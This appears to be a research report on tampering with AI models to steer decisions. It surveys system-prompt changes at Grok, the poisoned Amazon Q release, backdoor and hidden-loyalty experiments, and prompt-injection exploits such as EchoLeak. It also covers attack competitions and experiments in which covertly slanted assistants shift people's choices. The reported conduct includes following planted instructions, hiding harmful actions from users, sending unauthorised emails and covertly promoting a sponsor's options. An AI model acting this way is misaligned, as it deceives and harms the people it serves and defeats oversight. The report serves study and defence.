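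None of these reports mentions altered records or altered chatbot answers. The intruder wanted the chatbot's connections and had no interest in what it told people. The breach is worrying for steering because one supplier's tokens gave access to so many organisations. An intruder who could edit customer records, not just copy them, could also use them for retrieval poisoning.

### The Binance theft

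In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of it, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it.

Binance published its own account on 3 November. In *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, Muncaster (2026) reports that the intruders got malware onto an engineer's work computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October, working from that computer, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to compromise two other employees' machines. Nine days later, they started the theft with credentials stolen from one of those employees.

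Neither Muncaster nor Greig says what the AI tool was. It may have been an assistant that carried out the intruders' requests, or ordinary internal software with an AI feature and access to too many machines. Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the second possibility slightly better, though a careful company would do the same in either case.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack and that no other step needed a model (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He called the hack the first large incident to raise the question of what intruders can do with a victim's own AI. It is weak evidence about steering decision-makers, because the intruders used Binance's systems to authorise the transfers and never had to persuade an executive.

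Segal also pointed out that an engineer who suspects an interview was fake has a reason not to report it, since that means admitting to having looked for another job. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance. Court staff who use an assistant against the rules have a similar reason not to report it when it behaves oddly.

Nobody is known to have used stolen access to change an assistant's advice in any of these incidents. One explanation, from Banerjee and Aarne, is that theft pays criminals better. The other is that investigators look for exported files and missing money, and wouldn't have noticed a changed preference in one user's settings. The first explanation probably accounts for ordinary criminals, but it is much less convincing for a state group that reads an official's chats for a year.

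### Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to name the biggest spreader of misinformation and show its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok's response revealed an instruction to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction. He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and thought the change would help, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

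This was steering by omission, although it targeted general opinion rather than a specific decision. A user who saw only the answer could not have known that anything had been left out.

The next change, in May, was much cruder. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim, in reply to questions about subjects such as baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company conceded that someone had got round its review process for prompt changes, but did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

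The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) questions the lone-employee explanation. Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claim about South Africa, and this was the second time in three months that an unapproved change had moved Grok's answers towards its owner's views. But a company that wanted to persuade people would be unlikely to put the claim in replies about baseball. The public evidence doesn't establish who wanted the change. A single text edit was enough to alter the answers of a widely used assistant, which is the insider route that Banerjee and Aarne worry about.

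The Decoder also describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, even though xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have adjusted the model in other ways, such as further training. A routine update could also have had this effect unintentionally, and no one can tell which happened from a published system prompt.

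Over a holiday weekend in July, xAI openly changed Grok's instructions, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler. Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with its users. In a later apology, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed "deprecated code" for making Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X. *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the episode lasted 16 hours.

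These explanations are compatible. However, Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the July answers did not appear in its published history of system prompts, which he attributed to a manual publishing process. A user who checked the public prompts would therefore have missed that sentence, two months after xAI had promised transparency.

Users caught the February change because Grok displayed its reasoning, and the May change because its replies were public and absurd. An assistant that answers one official at a time inside a ministry leaves no public replies to compare. An instruction that took effect only when somebody asked about South African land policy would also have been much harder to notice. Six days after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, so xAI's customers may include people who make important decisions. But a government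 version of Grok might not use the public system prompt, and nobody has reported that any of the three changes affected an official decision.

Even a deliberate change can have effects its maker didn't want. In mid-May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives". That wording comes from Grok's own description of its prompt, which could be wrong. If the explanation is right, anyone who uses a vague instruction to slant answers on one subject risks being noticed, because the instruction may also produce bizarre answers on another.

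### The altered Amazon Q release

In July 2025, an outsider did something similar to Amazon Q, Amazon's assistant for programmers. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with excessive permissions, which let the intruder add code to the assistant's public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code contained a prompt telling the assistant to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources.

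The code reached users but did not run, which AWS attributed to a syntax error. AWS also reported that the code changed nothing in any customer's systems. It is less clear how the intruder got in. According to CyberInsider, the intruder claimed to have received administrator rights after submitting a change from a new account, but a researcher found no trace of that submission in the repository's logs. CyberInsider also reports that Amazon publicly acknowledged the release only after the news site 404 Media had reported on it.

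A typing mistake did more to protect Amazon's customers than any check on what went into the release. The intruder's instruction was so drastic that somebody would have noticed the first time it worked. An instruction to recommend one company's software slightly more often could have stayed in place much longer.

### Backdoors in the model

A backdoor is harder to remove than a bad prompt because the behaviour is built into the model, where nobody can simply read it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much training data someone would need to control to plant a backdoor. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and added documents to the training data that were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

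About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The researchers, like most people, had expected the largest model to require more, because it was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, about a sixth of the share that Vassilev of NIST warned about.

The finding makes it plausible that an outsider could plant a simple backdoor through public web pages, but doesn't show that such a backdoor could steer decisions. The one tested produced gibberish, which is easy to notice, while steering requires answers that look normal. The researchers said they did not know whether the result would hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Today's leading models are much larger, and developers train them further after pretraining, which might weaken a backdoor.

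In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time. In some tests, training the models against their bad behaviour taught them to hide the backdoor better.

### DeepSeek's code for disfavoured groups

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a test of DeepSeek-R1, a commercial Chinese model that anyone can download. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of who the software was for. Some of the 121 descriptions mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. CrowdStrike ran every combination of task and description five times.

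Without any such mention, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, an increase of 43% that CrowdStrike rounded to "almost 50%". Since this was one of the worst results among 121 variants, part of the rise could be due to chance. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the complete program in its reasoning.

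CrowdStrike could measure the model's output but couldn't determine its cause. The company thought sabotage unlikely and suggested that the behavior was an accident of training. Chinese rules require AI systems to uphold official values, and a model that has learned to treat certain names as bad might do worse work wherever they appear. The Washington Post, which reported an earlier version of the research, also raised the possibility that the code from those regions in the training data was of lower quality.

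The cause makes little difference to the person who receives the code. A user in Tibet could get worse code than a user elsewhere who made the same request, and neither would know unless they compared results. A backdoor that depends on who is asking would look the same from outside, so an investigator who found such a difference in a minister's assistant would still have to rule out an accident.

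### Audits for hidden loyalties

In 2026, researchers built models with hidden loyalties to test whether auditors could find them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes three small versions of the open model Qwen, each trained to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. The models were meant to do this only if the user had already expressed extreme views that favoured the politician, and to behave like normal assistants with everyone else.

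After training, each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of 200 test conversations with the intended kind of user. The models wrongly showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations with other users, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. The researchers then audited the models without looking at their internal workings. They used prepared prompts, including direct questions about loyalty, and an AI auditor that held its own conversations with the model.

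| What the auditor knew | Detection with prepared prompts | Behaviour in the AI auditor's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the model might have a hidden aim or loyalty | 0% | did not appear |
| What kind of user set it off | 0% | did not appear |
| Which politician it favoured | 0–17%, depending on the prompts and the model | hard to tell from an untampered model |
| Both | 18% for the middle-sized model | 40–50% |

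Even the last row is less useful than it looks, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of the AI auditor's conversations after the tampering, but in 70% before it. Small models go along with many extreme requests, so an auditor could easily conclude that an untampered one had been tampered with.

Another possible explanation for the low figures, besides good concealment, is that the loyalty was so narrow that it hardly existed outside conversations like those in the training data. When the researchers diluted the planted conversations with ordinary ones, the loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of their own tests, but only three times in 300 conversations with the AI auditor. A loyalty that an auditor can't trigger may not be much use to its owner either, although the researchers expect that better training data could make it more dependable.

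Inspecting the training data worked better. A second model read 100 random conversations from each diluted set and rated how worrying they were. In the set where 3.125% of the data was planted, it gave its top rating to three conversations, one of which was planted. About three of the 100 would have been planted, so it probably missed a couple, but one real example is enough to start an investigation. However, these planted conversations encouraged violence, whereas one in which the assistant shortens a tackle shop's objection would look like an ordinary summary. A ministry that downloads a finished model also usually can't see the training data.

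In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models with a wider range of hidden behaviours, 14 kinds in all, including secret loyalty to a country. The models did not disclose any of these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that sent the model many varied questions. Some techniques that worked well on their own helped the investigator little, so good results in isolation don't guarantee a successful audit.

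Auditors who can see a model's internal activity might be more likely to detect tampering. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites earlier work in which a simple classifier, trained on that activity, detected models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It is unclear whether the classifier would detect a loyalty that had been trained to evade it. Customers who rent a model over the internet can't use this method because the company doesn't give them access to the model's internal activity.

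### How tampering could single out one user

Someone who takes over an account has already singled out one user, but someone who tampers with the system prompt or the model needs the assistant to recognise the target. Assistants often have enough information to do this, such as the user's name and job from saved notes, an email signature, or a ministry's name at the top of a document. A prompt or a backdoor can make the assistant's behaviour depend on such details, just as Qwen's behaviour depended on the views the user had expressed. An operator can target one user more easily by sending a different system prompt to that account.

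A narrow condition is very hard to find by testing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* suggests trying each plausible condition with each plausible beneficiary, but acknowledges that this soon becomes too expensive. Testing 1,000 conditions with 100 beneficiaries, at 20 conversations per pair, would take two million conversations. A large AI company might be able to afford that, but it would still find nothing if the real condition was the name of an adviser who wasn't on the list.

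But narrow targeting also makes tampering harder. Ministers often have their staff use the assistant, so a backdoor that waits for the minister to sign in might never activate. If it responds to the minister's name anywhere in the context, it will also activate for journalists and opponents who ask about the minister, and one of them may notice. Precise targeting also takes more training. In the Qwen experiments, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after about 900 examples, while the loyalty took some 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. Even an attacker who succeeds may have to start again when the ministry moves to a new model.

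No published case shows anyone tampering with an assistant to change what it told one particular official. The Grok changes affected a live assistant, but they applied to all users. The flaws in DeepSeek's code depended on which group the request named, probably by accident, and the Qwen models were used only in the laboratory. A great many sign-ins are for sale, but no one has demonstrated this kind of tampering on a real victim through a stolen account.

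An auditor could adapt CrowdStrike's design to look for a case by giving an assistant the same documents and request many times, half from the adviser's account and half from a new one, and comparing the summaries. A difference would give investigators somewhere to start, but it wouldn't prove tampering. An adviser's saved preferences are supposed to change the answers, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in 2024 that several leading models answered less accurately when a user's profile suggested poor English or little education. Nobody seems to have published this kind of audit for a real official's account.

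## Tests of how easily assistants are steered

Researchers who plant the text themselves know where it is, so they can count how often it changes an assistant's output, while people who study real tampering can only examine the cases somebody noticed. Most tests with planted text measure effect and survival, the second and third links between a tampered input and a changed decision. One recent study also covers the last two links, but it uses language models in place of human decision-makers.

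### Demonstrations on real products

The best-known demonstration on an office assistant showed how to steal data. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research team, found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and send confidential material to the outsider's server. The employee did not have to click on anything. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the flaw could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history.

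Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it a "real-world" exploit because it affected a real product, though there were no known victims. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US vulnerability database rated it at 7.5. Both ratings measure the severity of leaking information, not how well the same email could have slanted an answer.

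Slanting an answer might have been easier than stealing the data. According to Reddy and Gujral, the researchers had to get past a filter on incoming text and then several safeguards on what could leave the company. A slanted answer doesn't need to leave the company, so they would have had to get past only the filter on incoming text. The researchers also got Copilot not to mention the email, which would have hidden the source of a slanted answer too. But they did not try to change the substance of an answer, and an employee who knew the subject might have noticed if they had.

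A similar flaw affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and can read a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the tool search for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer might have held no trace of the transfer. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

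In the study of calendar invitations, by contrast, Nassi and colleagues changed what the assistant told its user. They sent one of their own accounts an invitation with instructions in the title. The user asked Google's assistant about upcoming events and thanked it for the answer. The assistant then recommended investing in a crowdfunding project the researchers had chosen. In most of the study's 14 attack scenarios, the assistant took an action, such as deleting an event, but in this one it only gave advice.

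The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. By June, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and better detection of injected instructions. The confirmations would not stop a bad recommendation, but the other two measures might.

The steering was crude, since most people would find it odd to get an investment tip after asking about their meetings. Nassi and colleagues didn't test whether anyone would follow the tip. Using a risk scale they designed for private individuals, they rated its financial impact as negligible and its effect on the user's mood as minor. Those ratings are reasonable for spam, but they leave out the money someone might invest on the assistant's advice.

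### A public competition

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. The largest set of figures comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model. AI companies, including the makers of several of the models, helped design the scenarios, but participants saw the models only under false names.

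In each of 41 scenarios, the participant controlled part of an email, file, web page or other item that an AI agent was about to read. The aim was usually to make the agent do something harmful without any hint of it in its final answer. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the answer on concealment and, in some scenarios, on whether it misled the user about what the agent had done.

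One scenario closely resembles the doctored response in the fishing consultation. A user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. If the attack succeeds, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Most of the 41 scenarios concerned actions, such as operating a garage door or adding a flaw to a program, and the judges relied on the agent's answer alone in only two. The overall success rates therefore do not measure steering, though they do show how readily each model follows a stranger's text.

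A model that follows planted instructions may still reveal them in its final answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action much less often, and its answer passed in only 24% of those cases. However, the check relied on a language model's judgment, and a busy person might miss a hint that the model detected.

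The rules favoured the attackers in other ways. Participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked for the companies' additional filters to be turned off, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message.

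### What a success rate means

The competition produced several success rates for the same model, and they give very different impressions.

| What the rate counts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 100% of 37 | 35% of 37 |
| Attacks that worked when replayed from a collection of 2,679 past successes | 45% | 2.5% |

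(The organisers left four trial scenarios out of the first two rows.)

The first row includes every half-formed idea that participants tried and dropped, so it measures how often a random attempt works. That rate matters to an attacker with only one try and no practice. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle a task would learn more from the second row, because a determined attacker will keep trying. Attempts against Opus 4.5 failed 199 times out of 200, but participants still succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

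If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Developers' own tests show that this formula can mislead because attempts may not be independent. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card, a published account of a model's tests, that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would pass 98% by the twentieth, but it was 78.6% after 200. Retrying greatly increased the success rate, but attempts succeeded early against some targets and almost always failed against others.

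Safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, none of the 200 attempts worked, even without safeguards. A ministry would therefore learn very little from a single figure for "Opus 4.6" unless it came from a task like the ministry's own.

Someone responding to a consultation usually submits one document, but they can first practise in private on the same commercial assistant and submit only a version that worked. Their failed attempts would carry no risk of exposure. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. After practice, the chance that the submitted attack works could therefore be closer to 50% than to the 0.5% rate for a single attempt.

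That comparison assumes the practice run resembles the real one. The competition's participants could see everything the agent would read alongside their own text. A consultation respondent doesn't know what the other responses contain, what the adviser will ask or, in many cases, which model the department uses. Not knowing the model may protect the department less than it seems to, since the 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

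Newer models resist attacks better. Of the replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

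Some of this progress may be smaller than it appears, because people wrote the replayed attacks to beat older models. A new model can resist all of them and still fail against an attack written for it. The competition's rates of 0.5% to 8.5% are probably too high for today's best models facing the same attacks, but replaying those attacks doesn't test how the models would do against 464 people writing new ones to win a new prize.

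### Whether assistants will always be vulnerable

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that better training can't fully solve the problem. Many defences assume that the danger is a command hidden in data. The paper's counterexample is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the assistant should pay depends on whether the approval is real.

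They turn this into a short proof. Suppose the assistant has exactly the same information in two situations, but the approval is genuine in one and invented in the other. Because it can't tell the situations apart, it pays with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of wrongly paying the false claim is p, and its chance of wrongly refusing the genuine one is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more, however good the model is.

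The proof is sound, so the disagreement must be about how often such pairs of situations arise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that these pairs arise in every use of an assistant. If the assistant can check a digital signature or ask the head of department, the two situations no longer look the same and the proof doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the ambiguity to become more common as assistants work with less supervision, because an attacker can invent new contexts and each method of checking covers only some of them.

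The same proof applies to people. A clerk who can't check the approval has the same chance as an assistant of making one mistake or the other, and most organisations deal with this by having the clerk phone someone. The proof is a good argument against letting an assistant act on claims it can't check, but it doesn't show that assistants are worse than the staff they replace. It also doesn't establish how common false claims are. If one approval in a thousand is invented, an assistant that always pays will be wrong once in a thousand times, until dishonest people learn that it always pays and invent more approvals.

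The argument is weaker for advice than for actions. An assistant summarising the fishing consultation doesn't have to decide whether a respondent's figures are true, because it can accurately report that the respondent gives them. The adviser then has to judge the figures, but at least knows whose they are and may be able to check them. This only partly solves the problem, because a short summary can't attribute everything and the assistant still has to choose which unverified claims to include.

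Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks that did not authorise it to send anything. A second model wrote emails falsely implying that the user had already agreed to a reply, and revised any that failed. The assistant eventually sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Ordinary emails with similar false claims succeeded 0.67% of the time.

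Retrying accounts for only part of that difference, since the attacking model's first email worked 61.4% of the time. The attacking model had an advantage because it had access to the assistant's system prompt. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, from 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

The high rates depend partly on the assistant's system prompt in the experiment, which required it to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. This ruled out the easiest way to check a claim. A real assistant that asked "Did you agree to this?" would have stopped many of these attacks, though it would also have interrupted its user.

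In a separate experiment, a clear rule from the user made assistants much less likely to send unapproved emails. A colleague's email contained one request that the assistant could carry out and another, to write to somebody outside the organisation, that the user had not approved. Although nobody was attacking the assistant, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside emails needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero.

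### False passages in a document store

Retrieval poisoning also relies on false claims. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions a planted passage must meet. The search must select the passage for the user's question, and the passage must then cause the model to give the attacker's answer. These conditions correspond to reach and effect. A false report about fish stocks fails if the search never returns it, or if the model relies on a better source instead.

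PoisonedRAG reported success rates of around 90% for attacks that added five passages per question to a store of millions. The size of the store gave little protection because the search passed only a few passages to the model. The standard set-up passed five, so the planted text could fill every place. The attacker also knew the question in advance, the questions had short factual answers, and the models tested are now very old.

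Later work suggests that poisoning attacks are much less effective when there is more genuine text on the same subject. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attack methods and found that they worked well on standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions. This fits the coverage-gap explanation that Alyukov and colleagues gave for chatbots' citations of Pravda sites.

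The email experiments offer some indirect evidence about the second condition for newer models, because the emails contained false claims rather than commands and current models often accepted them. But those claims were about what the user had agreed to, and the result may not hold for claims about fish stocks, which other documents may contradict. A ministry's own document store is also harder to poison than the web, unless the ministry files outsiders' submissions in it.

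### Assistants that make suggestions

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the user of a steered assistant then chose what the attacker wanted. It studied proactive assistants, which offer suggestions and next steps without being asked each time.

In the main experiment, a user had to choose one of three options, such as products or travel plans. The assistant, running on GPT-5, could read the user's private notes or history. The provider of one option could write only the text attached to that option, and couldn't see anything private or change the facts about any option. The provider used this text to instruct the assistant to focus on that option, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with the next step.

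Six language models each simulated the user in three test environments. Each combination covered 144 cases with neutral text and the same 144 with the provider's instructions. The table gives averages across the six simulated users.

| Environment | User chose the provider's option: neutral text | User chose it: provider's instructions | Neutral cases in which the assistant tied that option to the user's needs |
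|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 36.0% |

The rise is large in all three environments, but the last column suggests that part of it comes from personalisation rather than bias. In the first two, the assistant hardly ever related the option to the user's circumstances until the provider told it to, so the instructions made its advice more personal as well as more slanted. In ProPerSim, the assistant already used the user's history, and the rise was smallest. A better comparison would start with an assistant that relates all three options to the user's needs, then add the provider's instructions.

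The provider's option was the strongest on the public facts in a third of the cases and met the user's basic requirements in all of them, so choosing it was not always a mistake. The simulated users were less likely to choose it when it was weaker on quality and cost, though some still did.

In a follow-up test, the researchers showed the simulated user 43 pairs of proposals again. It accepted 55.8% of those that only promoted the option and 60.5% after the researchers made them longer. It accepted 90.7% of those that correctly linked the option to the user's needs, and none of the versions with the wrong configuration. This makes steering harder to detect by looking for false statements, because the most effective proposals were accurate and relevant, even though they served an aim the user hadn't chosen.

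Wang and colleagues also ran 25 longer conversations about requests such as taking on an unpaid responsibility. The share in which the assistant supported the provider's goal rose from 32% to 92%, but the share in which the user fully agreed rose only from 8% to 24% (from two conversations to six). Even with simulated users, counting only the assistant's behaviour would have greatly overstated the change in users' decisions.

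The results also depend heavily on which model plays the user. With neutral text in the TGL environment, Gemini 3 Pro chose the provider's option in 35.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 1.4%. Since two models can differ that much on the same tasks, neither can be assumed to choose as a person would. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their figures predict what real users would do.

### What the tests leave out

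These experiments mostly tested short interactions. An agent in the competition had a single turn, and the longest conversations in the proactive study had five exchanges. A consultation takes weeks, during which the adviser may ask follow-up questions, a colleague may write a second summary, and the department may change models. Any of these could remove a slant. The delay could also help an attacker whose text is in the assistant's memory, because nobody will remember where the text came from by the time of the decision.

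Competing sources are mostly missing from these tests too. The email experiments gave the assistant a false claim and nothing to check it against, while the proactive study kept the rival options' text neutral. In real decisions, an opponent often supplies contrary evidence. In the fishing example, the tackle shop's figures are in the same bundle as the doctored response, and an assistant that notices the conflict might report it. Rival providers might also all try to steer the same assistant, and the proactive study doesn't show which would succeed.

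No real official took part in any of these tests. A minister may have met the tackle shop's owner, may have promised a shorter season in an election campaign, or may distrust the adviser's note. Any of these would make the minister harder to steer than a simulated user who knew only what was in a profile. But officials could also be easier to steer, because one with ten minutes before a meeting may not read the drawbacks near the end of a proposal, while a language model playing a user reads all of it.

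## Experiments on people advised by a slanted assistant

In tests by Wang and colleagues, simulated users often chose what a provider wanted, but only experiments on people can show whether people do the same. Several research teams have had participants make a choice, form a view or write something with help from a deliberately slanted assistant. These experiments test reliance and change, the last two links between a tampered input and a changed decision. They don't test the earlier links, because the researchers control the assistant's instructions, so they are a better guide to what a dishonest operator could do than to what a line of hidden text in one document could do.

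### Choosing with a slanted assistant

The clearest evidence about an actual choice comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, which most participants did not know. Some participants used an ordinary search page. Others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models, with instructions that varied between groups.

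| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to promote them and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% |

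(The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, counting zero for anyone who noticed nothing.)

When a neutral assistant listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, so the instruction to promote them changed the choice of about 34 people in 100. When the assistant also hid what it was doing, the figure was about 14 in 100. For the fishing consultation, multiplying the invented probabilities for reliance and change gives 6 in 100. Those guesses look low compared with the measured figures, but it is much easier to change someone's mind about a book.

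The participants' behaviour suggests that the choice mattered little to them. After choosing a book, each could keep it or take a dollar instead, and in every group more than 60% took the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40. People whom the assistant had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of genuine conviction, but it could equally mean that most people in every group had only a mild preference, which would have been easy to shift.

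Much of the assistants' steering consisted of underselling the unsponsored books. They added caveats to these books far more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flatter descriptions that were 67 words shorter on average. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the assistant undersold the alternatives. This is a correlation, because the experiment didn't control when the models used each tactic. The assistants rarely made things up. Underselling the alternatives is much like slanting the fishing summary by emphasis.

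In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices that would leave the user worse off. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial scenarios, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

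Some participants had a neutral assistant, and others had one with a hidden aim of getting them to prefer a particular harmful option. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim. The rate with the neutral assistant was 35.8% according to the paper's abstract but 28.3% according to its results section. In the emotional scenarios, people switched in about 42% of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim and 13% when it was neutral.

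A third version of the assistant had the hidden aim plus a list of established psychological tactics, and it did no better at getting people to switch. Whoever controls an assistant may not need to know any psychology, since the model can find ways to pursue an aim without being given tactics. The experiment was small, with roughly 39 people for each combination of assistant and type of scenario, and nobody spent real money. People also switched to harmful options fairly often after talking to the neutral assistant, so the 60% includes ordinary bad judgement as well as steering.

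Of these experiments, the one in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used the task most like an official's. The researchers asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant proposed a budget, got feedback from a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, asked it questions, and then submitted a final budget.

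Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the assistant's politics, even when those opposed their own. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. These shifts are modest, but in a real city they could decide whether a programme survives.

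These participants had committed to a budget before they heard from the assistant, and about half then asked for its opinion. The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different aspects of the budget. The conservative version talked about citizens' safety and the liberal one about fairness.

AI companies have run experiments of this kind too. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a model could push people towards wrong business decisions without their noticing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger programme that Google DeepMind has run since. In it, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro while the model pursued a covert goal. Participants could then act on their views, including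 by committing money.

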